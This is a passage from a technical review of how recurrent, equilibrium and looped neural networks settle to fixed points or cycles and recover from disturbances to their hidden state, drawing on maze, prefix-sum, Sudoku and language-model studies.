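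Zeroing the memory probably did the least harm because every run starts with a memory of zeros, so zeroing amounts to restarting with fewer steps left. A shuffled memory is unlike anything in the model's training. The fading noise also fixes the number of steps in each run, which limits the time for recovery. The model did better after the same interventions when the noise stayed at its maximum.

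Erasing the guess had the opposite effect, raising the share of puzzles solved to 88.09%. When fresh noise replaced the guess at every step and the model ran for enough steps, it solved 99.90% of puzzles, compared with 49.39% without noise. The researchers interpret the noise as exploration, and the results are consistent with a model that can get stuck at wrong answers. Right answers were much more stable. On puzzles with a unique solution, 99.24% of runs reached the solution and stayed there despite the noise.

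Recovery can also depend on which part of the state is still intact. *Resample the Answer* (2026) reports tests on a recursive Sudoku model with two hidden states, one for the current answer and one for the reasoning. When the researchers resampled the whole reasoning state, its cosine similarity to the reasoning state of an undisturbed copy was back up to 0.83 after one step. When they resampled the answer state instead, the similarity between the two reasoning states was only 0.565 after one step. The model seems to recompute its reasoning state at each step from the puzzle and the current answer, so it can replace a damaged reasoning state almost at once, but damage to the answer spreads to the reasoning.

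The timing of a disturbance also matters. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran small recursive models on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. One model, which uses attention, solved 875 puzzles at some point. It never lost the solution on 859 of them, and on the other 16 it lost the solution but recovered it by step 512, so there was little sign of overthinking.

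Krishna and colleagues then shifted the state by one ten-thousandth of its length in the direction that the block amplifies most. If the attention model had already solved the puzzle, the disturbance grew at first but disappeared within 16 steps. The disturbance lasted longer in a second model, which uses simpler layers instead of attention. While the attention model was still working on a puzzle, even a tiny shift in a random direction grew until the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states matched the length of the states themselves. Two such runs may still reach the same solution by different routes, as Bansal and colleagues' maze solvers did after early noise.

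## How is path independence measured, and what produces it?

Anil and colleagues measure path independence by comparing hidden states instead of answers. Their Asymptotic Alignment (AA) score needs at least two inputs, such as two mazes. They run the network on both mazes from a state of zeros and store the two end states. Then they run it on each maze again, starting from the other maze's end state. For each maze, they calculate the cosine similarity between its first and second end states, then average the results to get the score. The score is 1 if the two states always point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In their main comparisons, they restart each example from ten different states.

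The second run applies the same disturbance as the swap test of Bansal and colleagues, so a network that scores 1 has recovered from a very large disturbance, at least in the direction of its state.

Anil and colleagues also considered measuring how sensitive the end state is to small changes in the starting state, but this takes a lot of computation and covers only starting states near the one tested. Another option was the ordinary distance between end states. If one network's states are twice as long as another's but otherwise identical, its distances are twice as large, even though the two networks behave in the same way. Common training techniques change the length of the states, so distances from different training runs are hard to compare. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length.

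### What a high score can hide

Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. The end states (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, but a readout that outputs "yes" when the first number is above 1.5 would output "yes" only for the second state. The score can also be high because all of a network's states share a large component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 even though their second numbers have opposite signs. Comparing the end states of different problems would show how much of a high score comes from such a component.

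The score also doesn't measure how quickly a network recovers. In the prefix-sum experiments, Anil and colleagues ran each network for 512 iterations of Anderson acceleration, a solver that combines several earlier states to find a fixed point faster, so a network that recovers in 5 iterations could get the same score as one that needs 500. The Sudoku tests in *Resample the Answer* come closer to measuring recovery time because they compared a disturbed state with an undisturbed one after a single step.

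A path independence score measured with a solver may not apply to a network that simply applies its block repeatedly. Anil and colleagues observed that networks trained with Broyden's method, a quasi-Newton solver, had difficulty finding fixed points when run with plain iteration. The score from plain iteration is the relevant one for experiments that disturb a network and then let it run normally.

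The score covers only the starting states that the researchers tried, all of which the network itself reached on other problems. If the network has a second attractor whose basin contains none of these states, the score will still be 1.

### Searching for a bad starting state

Anil and colleagues used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimisation algorithm, to find starting states that the swaps might have missed. It adjusted the starting state to make the end state point as far away as possible from the usual one. They placed no limit on how far the starting state could move and repeated the search from several initial guesses. They tested 500 examples per network, using 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit prefix sums.

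| Network | Maximum iterations | AA score | AA score under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, path dependent | 12 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 87.12% | 0% |
| Maze, path independent | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Prefix sum, path dependent | 11 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 66.66% | 0% |
| Prefix sum, path independent | 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

The attack worked on the networks that already had low scores and had no measurable effect on the others. However, the path-independent networks had about 40 times as many iterations to recover. On mazes of the same size, the networks with recall that Bansal and colleagues tested needed 29 to 34 iterations on average after a swap, so 12 iterations might have been too few even for a network that would eventually have recovered. Lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues tried up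 to 60 iterations and chose 12 because it gave the network its highest accuracy.

A failed attack is also limited evidence of path independence, because the search can miss other attractors. The cube-root rule, for example, has attractors at 1 and −1, and every positive start leads to 1. After many iterations, moving the start from 3 to 2 barely changes the end state, so the gradient is almost zero. A search that begins at 3 therefore gets no information that negative starts lead to −1. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search checks path independence only locally, and that none of their measures can prove it for all starting states.

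### Path independence and harder problems

Anil and colleagues developed the score to test their hypothesis that, among networks that fit their training data, the path-independent ones make better use of extra iterations on harder problems. The condition about fitting the training data is necessary because a network that reaches the same wrong state from every starting point also scores 1.

For prefix sums, they trained 12 networks on 32-bit strings for each combination of solver and method of calculating gradients, varying the number of training iterations (6 or 32), the learning rate, and the use of weight normalisation, which rescales the weights. They tested every network on 300 strings at each of five lengths, from 16 to 256 bits. Networks with higher AA scores were more accurate if they ran for long enough. When they ran for only as many iterations as in training, all the networks did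 very poorly on the longer strings.

Extra iterations sometimes made path-dependent networks worse, even on problems of the size they had trained on, but did not make path-independent networks worse. Anil and colleagues found the same relationship between path independence and accuracy on mazes and on three quite different tasks: recognising blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying features of a graph.

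The relationship also holds for individual examples. In networks trained with the most successful method, described below, an answer was usually correct if different starts led to the same end state, and usually wrong if they didn't. A user could therefore check an answer without knowing the correct one by restarting the network from a different state and comparing the end states.

Most of the low scores in these otherwise path-independent networks occurred because the solver diverged, meaning that the state never settled near any attractor. Settling at a second, wrong attractor was therefore not the typical failure in this experiment. A simpler check of whether the state has stopped moving might catch many of the same errors, but it would also flag some examples that had high scores and correct answers but never came to rest.

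### Training that raises or lowers path independence

Accuracy and path independence could be correlated across networks because of a common cause. For example, a good learning rate might increase both. Anil and colleagues therefore took the 12 prefix-sum configurations that used plain iteration and ordinary backpropagation, and retrained them in three ways.

In the first change, they started half of the training examples from zeros and half from random noise. They kept the zeros because the tests start from zeros. In the second, they ran the network for a random number of iterations at each training step, between 3 and 63 for six of the networks and between 32 and 64 for the others. Both changes raised the AA score and improved accuracy, on strings of the training length and on longer ones.

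The third change was a penalty designed to reduce path independence. For each training example, they ran the network from three random starts and added a loss term that grew when the end states were aligned. AA scores and accuracy both fell. The retrained networks stayed on roughly the same trend line between AA score and accuracy as the original ones.

These experiments give good evidence that training conditions can produce path independence. A network that has to give the right answer from random starting states learns to reach it regardless of where it starts. Networks trained with only a few iterations were far from settled after the usual number of iterations, with low AA scores and poor accuracy. When they ran for much longer, they became path independent and solved all strings of the training length and nearly all 64-bit strings. They had learned a step that leads to the answer when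 repeated, although they never repeated it enough times during training to get there.

The evidence that path independence *causes* better generalisation is less direct, because each change to the training also altered other things. Random iteration counts gave the networks more iterations on average: the two ranges averaged 33 and 48, while the original networks used 6 or 32. The penalty forces the readout to decode the same answer from states that point in different directions, which could itself reduce accuracy. Random starts are the cleanest of the three changes because they kept the number of iterations the same, but they also add noise to training, which often helps networks generalise. The shared trend line makes a common mechanism plausible. A stronger test would include a training change that adds as much noise as random starts without changing path independence.

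How the gradient is calculated also affects path independence. Deep equilibrium models can train with implicit gradients, which depend on the end state and not on the route to it. Anil and colleagues report that training this way improves both path independence and accuracy.

Training can also slow recovery. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, report that as equilibrium models become more accurate during training, the solver commonly needs more and more steps to reach the same tolerance, sometimes over three times as many by the end. They interpret this as a tendency to learn "deeper" computations. Such a network may reach the same end state from every start and still take longer to return to it than it did early in training.

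### One fixed point by design

Instead of testing a trained network, a designer can restrict its weights so that it has exactly one fixed point for every input. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, do this for blocks of the form

z(t+1) = σ(Wz(t) + Ux + b)

where W, U and b are weights and σ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They require that, for some m above zero and every vector v,

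vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖²

If the state is a single number, this means W must be at most 1 − m. The slope of σ is never above 1, so as z increases, the block's output rises more slowly than z. The two can therefore be equal at only one value of z, the fixed point.

Training would normally push W outside the allowed range. To prevent this, Winston and Kolter define W as (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ and train A and B instead. AᵀA can only increase the left side of the condition, and B − Bᵀ has no effect on it, so every choice of A and B is allowed.

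Repeating a block may not lead to its fixed point, even if it has only one. W can't be too large, but it can be very negative. Suppose a block replaces z with 6 − 5z, or with 0 if the result is negative. Its only fixed point is 1. If a disturbance moves the state to 1.1, the next states are 0.5, 3.5, 0 and 6, and the network then keeps alternating between 0 and 6. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) also notes that plain iteration of these networks often does not converge.

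Winston and Kolter therefore use solvers. The simplest one moves the state only part of the way toward the block's output at each step. In the example, mixing 90% of z with 10% of 6 − 5z gives 0.4z + 0.6. From 1.1, the state moves to 1.04, then 1.016, and approaches 1. If the fraction taken from the block's output is small enough, this solver converges linearly, meaning that the distance to the fixed point shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) states the same result for this family of solvers. The guarantee therefore covers recovery when the solver is running, but not when an experimenter disturbs the state and then applies the block without the solver.

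The main drawbacks are slower computation and possibly lower accuracy. The faster solver that Winston and Kolter prefer multiplies by the inverse of a large matrix, which makes its convolutions two to three times slower than ordinary ones. Their best network classified 89% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Bai and colleagues report that an unrestricted equilibrium model reached 93.6%, but it had ten times as many parameters. When Winston and Kolter tried to train unrestricted equilibrium models with the same structure as their small networks, all the unrestricted models diverged within a few passes through the data.

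### Limiting sensitivity to the input

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, found a looser condition that still guarantees a single fixed point. Each number in the state can have its own positive weight when checking W. The matrix W = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], under which a disturbance grew tenfold before dying out, fails Winston and Kolter's condition but passes the looser one if the state's second number has more than 100 times the weight of the first.

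Revay and colleagues also prove that a continuous-time version of such a network is a contraction. A continuous-time network moves gradually and can't overshoot the way the 6 − 5z block does, so this result does not cover plain iteration either.

Their networks can also guarantee a limit on how much the output changes when the input changes. If the bound is γ, moving the input by a distance of 1 moves the output by at most γ. This protects against small malicious changes to an image, but it does not cover damage to the hidden state, where the input stays the same.

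On handwritten digits, requiring a single fixed point didn't increase the test error, while strictly limiting the network's sensitivity to its input increased it considerably. With only the first requirement, the error was 2.03%, compared with 2.08% for an unrestricted network. Adding a sensitivity limit γ of 1 raised the error to 2.36%, and a γ of 0.2 raised it to 7.41%. Limiting sensitivity also reduced the error under attacks of a fixed size from 56% to 14.4%. However, digit recognition is an easy task that doesn't need many iterations.

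### Contraction by design, and a softer alternative

Bear and colleagues come closest to guaranteeing the kind of recovery that matters for single-iteration ablation, because their contractive block should recover under plain iteration. They divide each convolution's weights by an estimate of how much the convolution can stretch its input. They also replace the usual residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and can stretch distances, with a weighted average of the two. Input injection needs no limit, because adding the same vector to two states doesn't change the distance between them. The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are, and Bear and colleagues call the resulting contraction factor approximate.

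This design made training much more reliable in narrow networks. On 512-bit prefix sums, 28 of 30 training runs exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 2 of 30 for equally narrow networks with recall but no restriction. Bear and colleagues also changed the activation function and added normalisation outside the repeated block, so the improvement may not come from contraction alone. On chess puzzles, the two designs did about equally well.

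When Bear and colleagues trained their networks on 9 × 9 mazes, the size Bansal and colleagues had used, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes. Bear and colleagues had to train on 17 × 17 mazes instead.

Bai and colleagues use a softer method that gives no guarantee. During training, they penalise the size of the Jacobian at the end state. To save computation, they multiply the Jacobian by one random vector and penalise the squared length of the result, which on average equals the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries. The square root of that sum is at least as large as the spectral radius, so reducing the sum tends to speed up recovery from small disturbances.

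In a language model, the penalty cut the number of solver steps from 30 to 12 but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.0 to 24.9. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it cut the number of steps by about half and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training needed about 30% more memory. Bai and colleagues write that the penalty eases the growing instability but doesn't remove its cause. Since it acts only at the end state the solver found, it can't rule out other attractors. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) applied the penalty at a randomly chosen state along the solver's path, because its searches could take more than 80 iterations and had to be stable throughout.

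### Does a guarantee limit what a network can learn?

Bai and colleagues argue that forcing a network to be a contraction might severely limit what it can represent. A solver can find fixed points that plain iteration would move away from, and a contraction has no such points. Anil and colleagues regard the question as open.

The restriction doesn't limit what a large enough block can compute. If g(x) is the correct answer to problem x, the rule 0.5z + 0.5g(x) is a contraction that settles at g(x). But this block must compute the whole answer in a single iteration, so there is no point in repeating it. The disagreement therefore concerns small blocks that need many iterations.

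For these, contraction does have a drawback, because it limits how much a distant part of the maze can affect a cell's final value. Suppose that two mazes differ only in a region so far from some cell that its effects take more than 1,000 iterations to arrive. If the network starts from the same state on both mazes, its values at that cell are still identical after 1,000 iterations. If each iteration shrinks distances to at most 99% of their previous value, each state's distance from its fixed point is by then at most about 0.00004 times what it was at the start. The two fixed points therefore differ at that cell by less than a ten-thousandth of the larger starting distance, and the readout would have to detect this difference to give different answers there.

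With a factor of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the difference could be large enough to read. This is why one would keep the factor close to 1, as Bear and colleagues do. But it weakens the guarantee on recovery, because halving a disturbance could then take almost 7,000 iterations.

Path independence does not require this compromise. For example, a block could update a chain of 1,000 numbers so that, at every iteration, the first number copies the input and each of the others copies its left neighbour. After 1,000 iterations, every number equals the input, whatever the starting state, so the signal has reached the far end at full strength. A disturbance also travels along the chain at full strength until it drops off the end, so the block is not a contraction in ordinary length. It is a contraction if length is measured with each number counting half as much as its left neighbour. A design that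 enforces contraction in ordinary length would exclude this network, even though the network recovers completely from any disturbance.

The published experiments don't settle how much this matters in practice. The restricted and unrestricted networks also differ in size, solver or activation function, and several of the unrestricted ones failed to train. A direct comparison would need networks of the same size that all train successfully, on problems that require information to travel a long way.

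## Must a network reach a single fixed point in order to recover?

Recurrent networks that solve mazes can recover the right answer even if their hidden state never reaches a fixed point. Reaching a fixed point, ending in the same place from every starting state, and giving the right answer are separate properties, and a network can have any one of them without the others.

Suppose a readout answers "yes" when the state z is above 0, and "yes" is correct. The cube-root rule always comes to rest, but where it does so depends on the start, and from a negative start its answer is wrong. The rule that replaces z with *minus* its cube root ends up in the same cycle, alternating between 1 and −1, from every start except 0, so its answer changes at every iteration. The counting rule, which adds 1 each time, never comes to rest, and runs from two different starts never meet, but from any start its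 answer eventually becomes "yes" and stays that way.

Disturbing the counting rule therefore changes the state permanently but the answer only temporarily. Viakhirev and colleagues describe a similar weak form of settling in trained networks, in which the answer stays the same while the state keeps moving in directions that don't affect the readout.

The three properties also occur separately in trained networks. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that a small looped transformer, early in training, settled at different fixed points from different starts, and that most of these fixed points were wrong answers. The path-dependent maze solver solved most mazes from its usual start, but none from the starts that Anil and colleagues found by attacking it.

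### Path independence without coming to rest

Anil and colleagues ran one maze network for up to 200 iterations with two solvers, plain iteration and Broyden's method. The solvers led to different limit cycles, but the network's AA score was 0.99 with both, and it solved 99.98% of mazes with plain iteration and 99.97% with Broyden's method.

Each solver has its own rule for turning the block's output into the next state, so changing the solver also changes where the state goes. A difference between solvers therefore doesn't mean that plain iteration can end in two different cycles on the same maze. The AA score compares different starts under the same solver.

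The cycles were also small. When plain iteration ended in a cycle, successive states differed by between 0.49% and 1.5% of the state's length, depending on the size of the maze. A 1.5% difference corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.9999, so such a cycle and a fixed point get nearly the same AA score. On prefix sums, Anil and colleagues found a gradual transition between examples that came to rest and those that ended in an orbit around a fixed point.

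A network that settles into a cycle of two or more states can return to that cycle after a disturbance but be at a different point in it than it would otherwise have been. For example, the rule that replaces z with minus its cube root takes a state of 1 to −1, then 1, then −1. If a disturbance moves the state from 1 to 0.5, it continues −0.79, 0.93, −0.97 and soon approaches the undisturbed sequence. If the disturbance moves it to −0.5 instead, it continues 0.79, −0.93, 0.97, which approaches the same cycle but is always at the opposite point from an undisturbed copy. A researcher who compared the two copies at the same iteration would wrongly conclude that the network had not returned to its attractor.

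A repeating external input can bring a disturbed network back to a repeating cycle of states. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that navigated mazes or played simple video games. Each agent repeated the same task over many episodes and kept its hidden state from one episode to the next. Once an agent had adapted to the task, its hidden state followed a closed loop, and it soon returned to the loop after the researchers disturbed the hidden state or the environment. When they ran two copies of an agent from slightly different states, the difference tended to shrink in trained agents and grow in agents with random weights.

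Each new episode returns the agent to the start of the task, so it receives a similar sequence of observations again. Li and colleagues attribute the loops to this repetition. The loops therefore arise from the agent and its environment together, and don't show that the network would cycle if its input stayed the same.

A network can also have a high AA score when its solver stops far from a fixed point. Anil and colleagues measured the residual, which is how far one more application of the block would move the state. They compared two equilibrium models, one trained with standard implicit gradients and the other with an approximation that needs less computation.

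| Training gradients | Maze size | Solver step limit | Residual | AA score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 9 × 9 | 40 | 11.83 | 0.96 | 99.96% |
| Standard | 9 × 9 | 40 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 99.99% |
| Approximate | 25 × 25 | 400 | 0.016 | 0.99 | 99.88% |
| Standard | 25 × 25 | 400 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 100% |

Anil and colleagues cite the residual of 11.83 as evidence that a network can be path independent without converging during training. But the same model had a much smaller residual on larger mazes, where its solver could take ten times as many steps. On the small mazes, the solver had probably run out of steps. The limit cycles are therefore better evidence that a path-independent network need never settle at a fixed point. The residual shows only that different starting states can lead to states pointing in nearly the same direction, and to the right answer, well before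 the network stops changing state.

*Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar result for an equilibrium model whose design guarantees convergence. A variant without the guarantee had larger residuals, but both versions kept their accuracy through 100 iterations.

### How often do maze solvers cycle?

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested two existing networks of equal size. DT-Net is a deep-thinking network with recall that Bansal and colleagues trained with the progressive loss. PI-Net is an equilibrium model by Anil and colleagues, trained with random starts and random iteration counts to encourage path independence. Knutson and colleagues ran both on 100 mazes of each size for 3,400 iterations and analysed roughly the last 400 states.

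The distance between successive states is not enough to identify a cycle. It stays constant when the state alternates between two points, and it can rise and fall when the state alternates between two loops. Knutson and colleagues therefore used topological data analysis, which measures the shape of a set of points. The method draws a ball around each state, enlarges the balls, and counts the clusters and holes that persist over a wide range of ball sizes. One cluster without a hole means the state came to rest, two clusters without holes mean it alternated between two points, and two clusters with a hole each mean it alternated between two loops.

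PI-Net came to rest on every maze. DT-Net rarely did, as these counts out of 100 mazes show:

| Maze size | At rest | Two points | Two loops | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 19 × 19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 × 29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39 × 39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 × 49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 59 × 59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

Bansal and colleagues had found that the steps between states shrink in networks with recall, which suggested a fixed point. The cycles are compatible with that finding, because steps can shrink at first and then level off above zero. In practice, though, programs often stop iterating when the steps become small enough, and Knutson and colleagues point out that a network that alternates between two points may never meet that condition.

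Cycling did not make DT-Net less accurate. With 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. PI-Net became less accurate on mazes larger than 59 × 59, even though it reached a fixed point on every 69 × 69 test maze.

Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between cycling and accuracy. They could not have detected one within either network, because DT-Net made no errors on these mazes and PI-Net never cycled. But the results do show that a network can be right while cycling, and that reaching a fixed point does not guarantee a correct answer.

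DT-Net applied its block repeatedly, while PI-Net used Broyden's method, so these results don't show that PI-Net's block is inherently more stable. DT-Net's block may have fixed points that a solver would find but repeated application moves away from, like the rule 6 − 5z in the previous section.

PI-Net's accuracy depended on the solver too. Broyden's method builds an approximation of an inverse Jacobian, and a setting limits the approximation's detail. With the limit at 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000 for their experiments. Some of the remaining errors on large mazes may therefore come from the solver rather than from what the network learned.

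Knutson and colleagues did not disturb DT-Net's hidden states or measure its path independence, but Bansal and colleagues found that a network of the same design solved every maze after noise, zeros and swaps. Together, the studies suggest that a maze solver can recover its answer without a fixed point to return to. A direct test would disturb DT-Net while it is cycling and check both the answer and the cycle it returns to.

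### Mazes that are different, not just larger

The training mazes had no loops, and each route started at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues changed these features one at a time.

When the start could have more than one neighbouring cell, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Accuracy fell further as the number of neighbours increased. Maze size had little effect on the failure rate, and extra iterations did not eliminate the failures.

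Loops caused a steeper drop in accuracy. Knutson and colleagues created loops by removing walls at random, and the accuracy of both networks fell rapidly as they removed more walls. DT-Net's answers no longer changed after 30 iterations.

Dead-end filling can't remove a loop because a loop has no dead end, and DT-Net also left loops in its answers to these mazes. Across 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

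However, DT-Net often fails on loop-free mazes where the start has several neighbours. Dead-end filling solves these mazes, so DT-Net does not simply carry out that method.

Training on mazes with a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy. But as Knutson and colleagues added more loops to the training mazes, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes.

A network that reaches the same wrong answer from every start will also return to that answer after a disturbance, and comparing end states from different starts will not reveal the error. None of these studies measured the AA score on mazes with loops, so how often this happens is unknown.

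In a maze with loops, a network can also be path dependent and still always be right. The maze may have two equally short routes, and the network could settle on either one depending on its starting state. A disturbance might then switch it permanently from one correct answer to another, and a researcher who checked only whether the answer was correct would not notice.

### Restoring a memory or recomputing an answer

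Maze solvers with recall receive the whole maze at every iteration, but a network that reads a string one symbol at a time has to use its hidden state to store what it needs from earlier symbols.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a string contains an even number of a's. Reading a "b" should not change the result so far, so the state must stay on the "even" or "odd" side it was already on, however many b's follow. If the input "b" had only one attractor, a long run of b's would erase the count. The network therefore needs at least two attractors for that same input, so it can't be path independent.

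Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained small recurrent networks on this task, on others like it, and on adding two numbers digit by digit. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a finite number of internal states can recognise.

The hidden states formed tight clusters, 8 in a network for one of the languages and 14 in a network for base-4 addition. A given input symbol moved every state in a cluster to the same next cluster, so the clusters worked like the internal states of a simple machine, which Oliva and Lago-Fernández could write down. They could reduce the 8-cluster network's machine to five states without changing which strings it accepted.

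To test stability, they placed a network in one of its clusters, added random noise to the state and continued with the input. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.2, and the active neurons had values close to −1 or 1. Within about two steps, the states returned to near the centres of the clusters they would have reached without noise.

This fast recovery comes from the activation function, tanh, which is almost flat near −1 and 1. At an output of 0.99, its slope is 0.02, so a small change in a neuron's input barely changes its output. Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise during training, which pushed active neurons towards these flat regions. The networks also classified strings of a million symbols without errors, although no training string was longer than 100.

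The researchers tested only small disturbances, but the effect of a larger one is predictable because each cluster leads to a definite next cluster. If the disturbance moves the state into another cluster, the network continues as if it had read a different string. The new cluster is just as stable, so the network will preserve the error instead of correcting it.

How long such an error lasts depends on the task. In the even-or-odd task, a switch from "even" to "odd" makes every later result wrong until a separator symbol starts a new string. In base-4 addition, the network has to store only whether to carry a 1. A wrong carry makes the next digit of the result wrong, but it changes the next carry only if the two new digits add up to exactly 3. If their sum is smaller, the next carry is always 0, and if it is larger, the next carry is always 1. The state therefore usually recovers within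 a step or two, because later input makes the lost information irrelevant, but the wrong digit remains in the output.

Designers can also add a separate mechanism for restoring memories. In *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) placed a second network inside a recurrent one. After each input symbol, the second network ran for 15 iterations to move the hidden state towards states common in training. They trained it to remove noise added to hidden states. When the task was to decide whether ten bits contained an odd number of 1s, the second network improved accuracy on new strings and on familiar strings with noisy input.

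Lamb and colleagues expected more difficulty with the task of deciding whether most bits in a string were 1s. The network has to distinguish many counts in this task, and a mechanism that pulls nearby states together could merge the states for two counts. The mechanism still helped on short new strings, but not on long ones. In general, as a network stores more memories in the same space, a smaller disturbance may turn one into another.

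A network that restores a memory and a path-independent network that recomputes its answer both recover from small noise, but other changes affect them differently:

| Change | Network that restores a memory | Network that recomputes from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise in the state | Returns to the same memory | Returns to the same answer |
| State replaced with one from another problem | Keeps the other problem's memory | Solves the current problem again |
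| Input removed after the network has settled | Can keep the memory | Loses the answer |
| Input replaced with another problem | Can keep information about the old problem | Moves to the new problem's answer |

A network that recomputes can recover from a much larger disturbance to its state, but it needs access to the input and enough time. After a state swap, the maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues needed at least as many iterations to recover as they normally take to solve a maze. The string-reading networks recovered from small noise in about two steps, but only because the noise had not destroyed their memory.

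Small noise therefore can't show whether a network recovers by recomputing the answer from its input or by relying on its stored state. Swapping the states of two problems can, provided that the network has time to settle and its input still contains the whole problem. The network has recomputed the answer if it then solves the problem in its input, and was relying on its stored state if it keeps the answer to the other problem.

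## Do looped transformers settle and recover?

A looped transformer with input injection receives the whole text or puzzle at every iteration, so it could in principle rebuild a damaged state as the maze solvers do. Researchers have shown that many of these models settle, but they have tested recovery much less, and mostly in puzzle solvers with a few million parameters. The language model measurements below come from runs without perturbations to the hidden state.

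### Language models: a fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 grade-school maths problems for 128 iterations. The models included Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues introduced, and Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary language model that other researchers converted into a looped one. Blayney and colleagues treated the state after iteration 128 as an approximate fixed point and measured each earlier state's distance from it.

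| Model | Layers in the loop | Usual iterations in training | Input injection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

The steps between Ouro's successive states also became small, but the state never came to rest.

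A block contains several layers, and each one changes the state. Suppose a network applies the halving rule in two layers, the first adding x and the second halving the result. With x = 1, the state between iterations stays at 1, but within each iteration it goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1. Blayney and colleagues prove that, for any block, once the whole block maps a state to itself, the state after each layer also repeats from one iteration to the next. The settled state therefore follows a closed path through the layers. Unlike the limit cycles of the maze solvers, this path closes within a single iteration. A researcher checking for recovery has to compare states after the same layer.

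Attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, also settle. Each layer computes its pattern from the current state with the same parameters at every iteration, so a small change in the state changes the pattern only slightly. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in a layer's pattern is at most a constant times the change in its input. Over eight iterations, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern at other iterations. This was true even of Ouro, although its patterns drifted when it ran for much longer.

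Geiping and colleagues noticed that Huginn's state circles or drifts steadily on some tokens. To find out how common this is, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the test set. About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. This rose to 0.14% when the problem came after a long description of the assistant's personality. Replacing that description with the same number of padding tokens gave 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. For Retrofitted Llama, the figure rounded to zero in every test.

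These percentages depend on a generous definition of settling. A token counted as settled if the cosine similarity to its final state was at least 0.95 (an angle of at most about 18 degrees) at 90% of the iterations compared. The small cycles in Anil and colleagues' maze network would have counted as fixed points by this definition. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages vary with them, although non-settling tokens were rare under all the settings they tried.

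### What keeps a language model's state from drifting

Unlike the other three models, Ouro has no input injection and no separate layers before or after the loop. It also arranges its normalisation differently. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. Some models normalise only what each layer reads (pre-norm), which lets the state grow. Others also normalise the state (outer normalisation, most commonly post-norm).

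To separate these influences, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random, untrained weights and tried different arrangements of normalisation with and without input injection. Every arrangement was unstable without injection. Most were stable with it, but Ouro's was not.

Pre-norm models without injection appeared to settle when judged by cosine similarity, but their states kept growing. Once a state has length 1,000, a step of length 1 hardly changes its direction. The AA score could be misleading for the same reason.

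Input injection alone was not enough to make trained models settle. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models, with 140 million parameters, in which a single number ρ sets how much of the old state each iteration carries over directly. All versions received the input at every iteration. Training used 8 iterations on average and at most 16, and testing used up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. With ρ = 0.25, the state stayed bounded, prediction quality held steady and the attention patterns stayed close to those at iteration 16. Because the models differed only in how they carried over the old state, this experiment is better evidence for the effect of stability than the comparison between Ouro and the others.

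Blayney and colleagues disabled a component of Retrofitted Llama, though not to test recovery. They zeroed the output of part of the second layer, which runs only once, before the loop starts. The attention patterns inside the loop then no longer varied from layer to layer as they do in an ordinary transformer. Because the loop receives the component's output at every iteration, disabling it changes the loop's input every time, and later iterations have no undamaged copy of the input with which to undo the change.

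### Language models that get worse with more iterations

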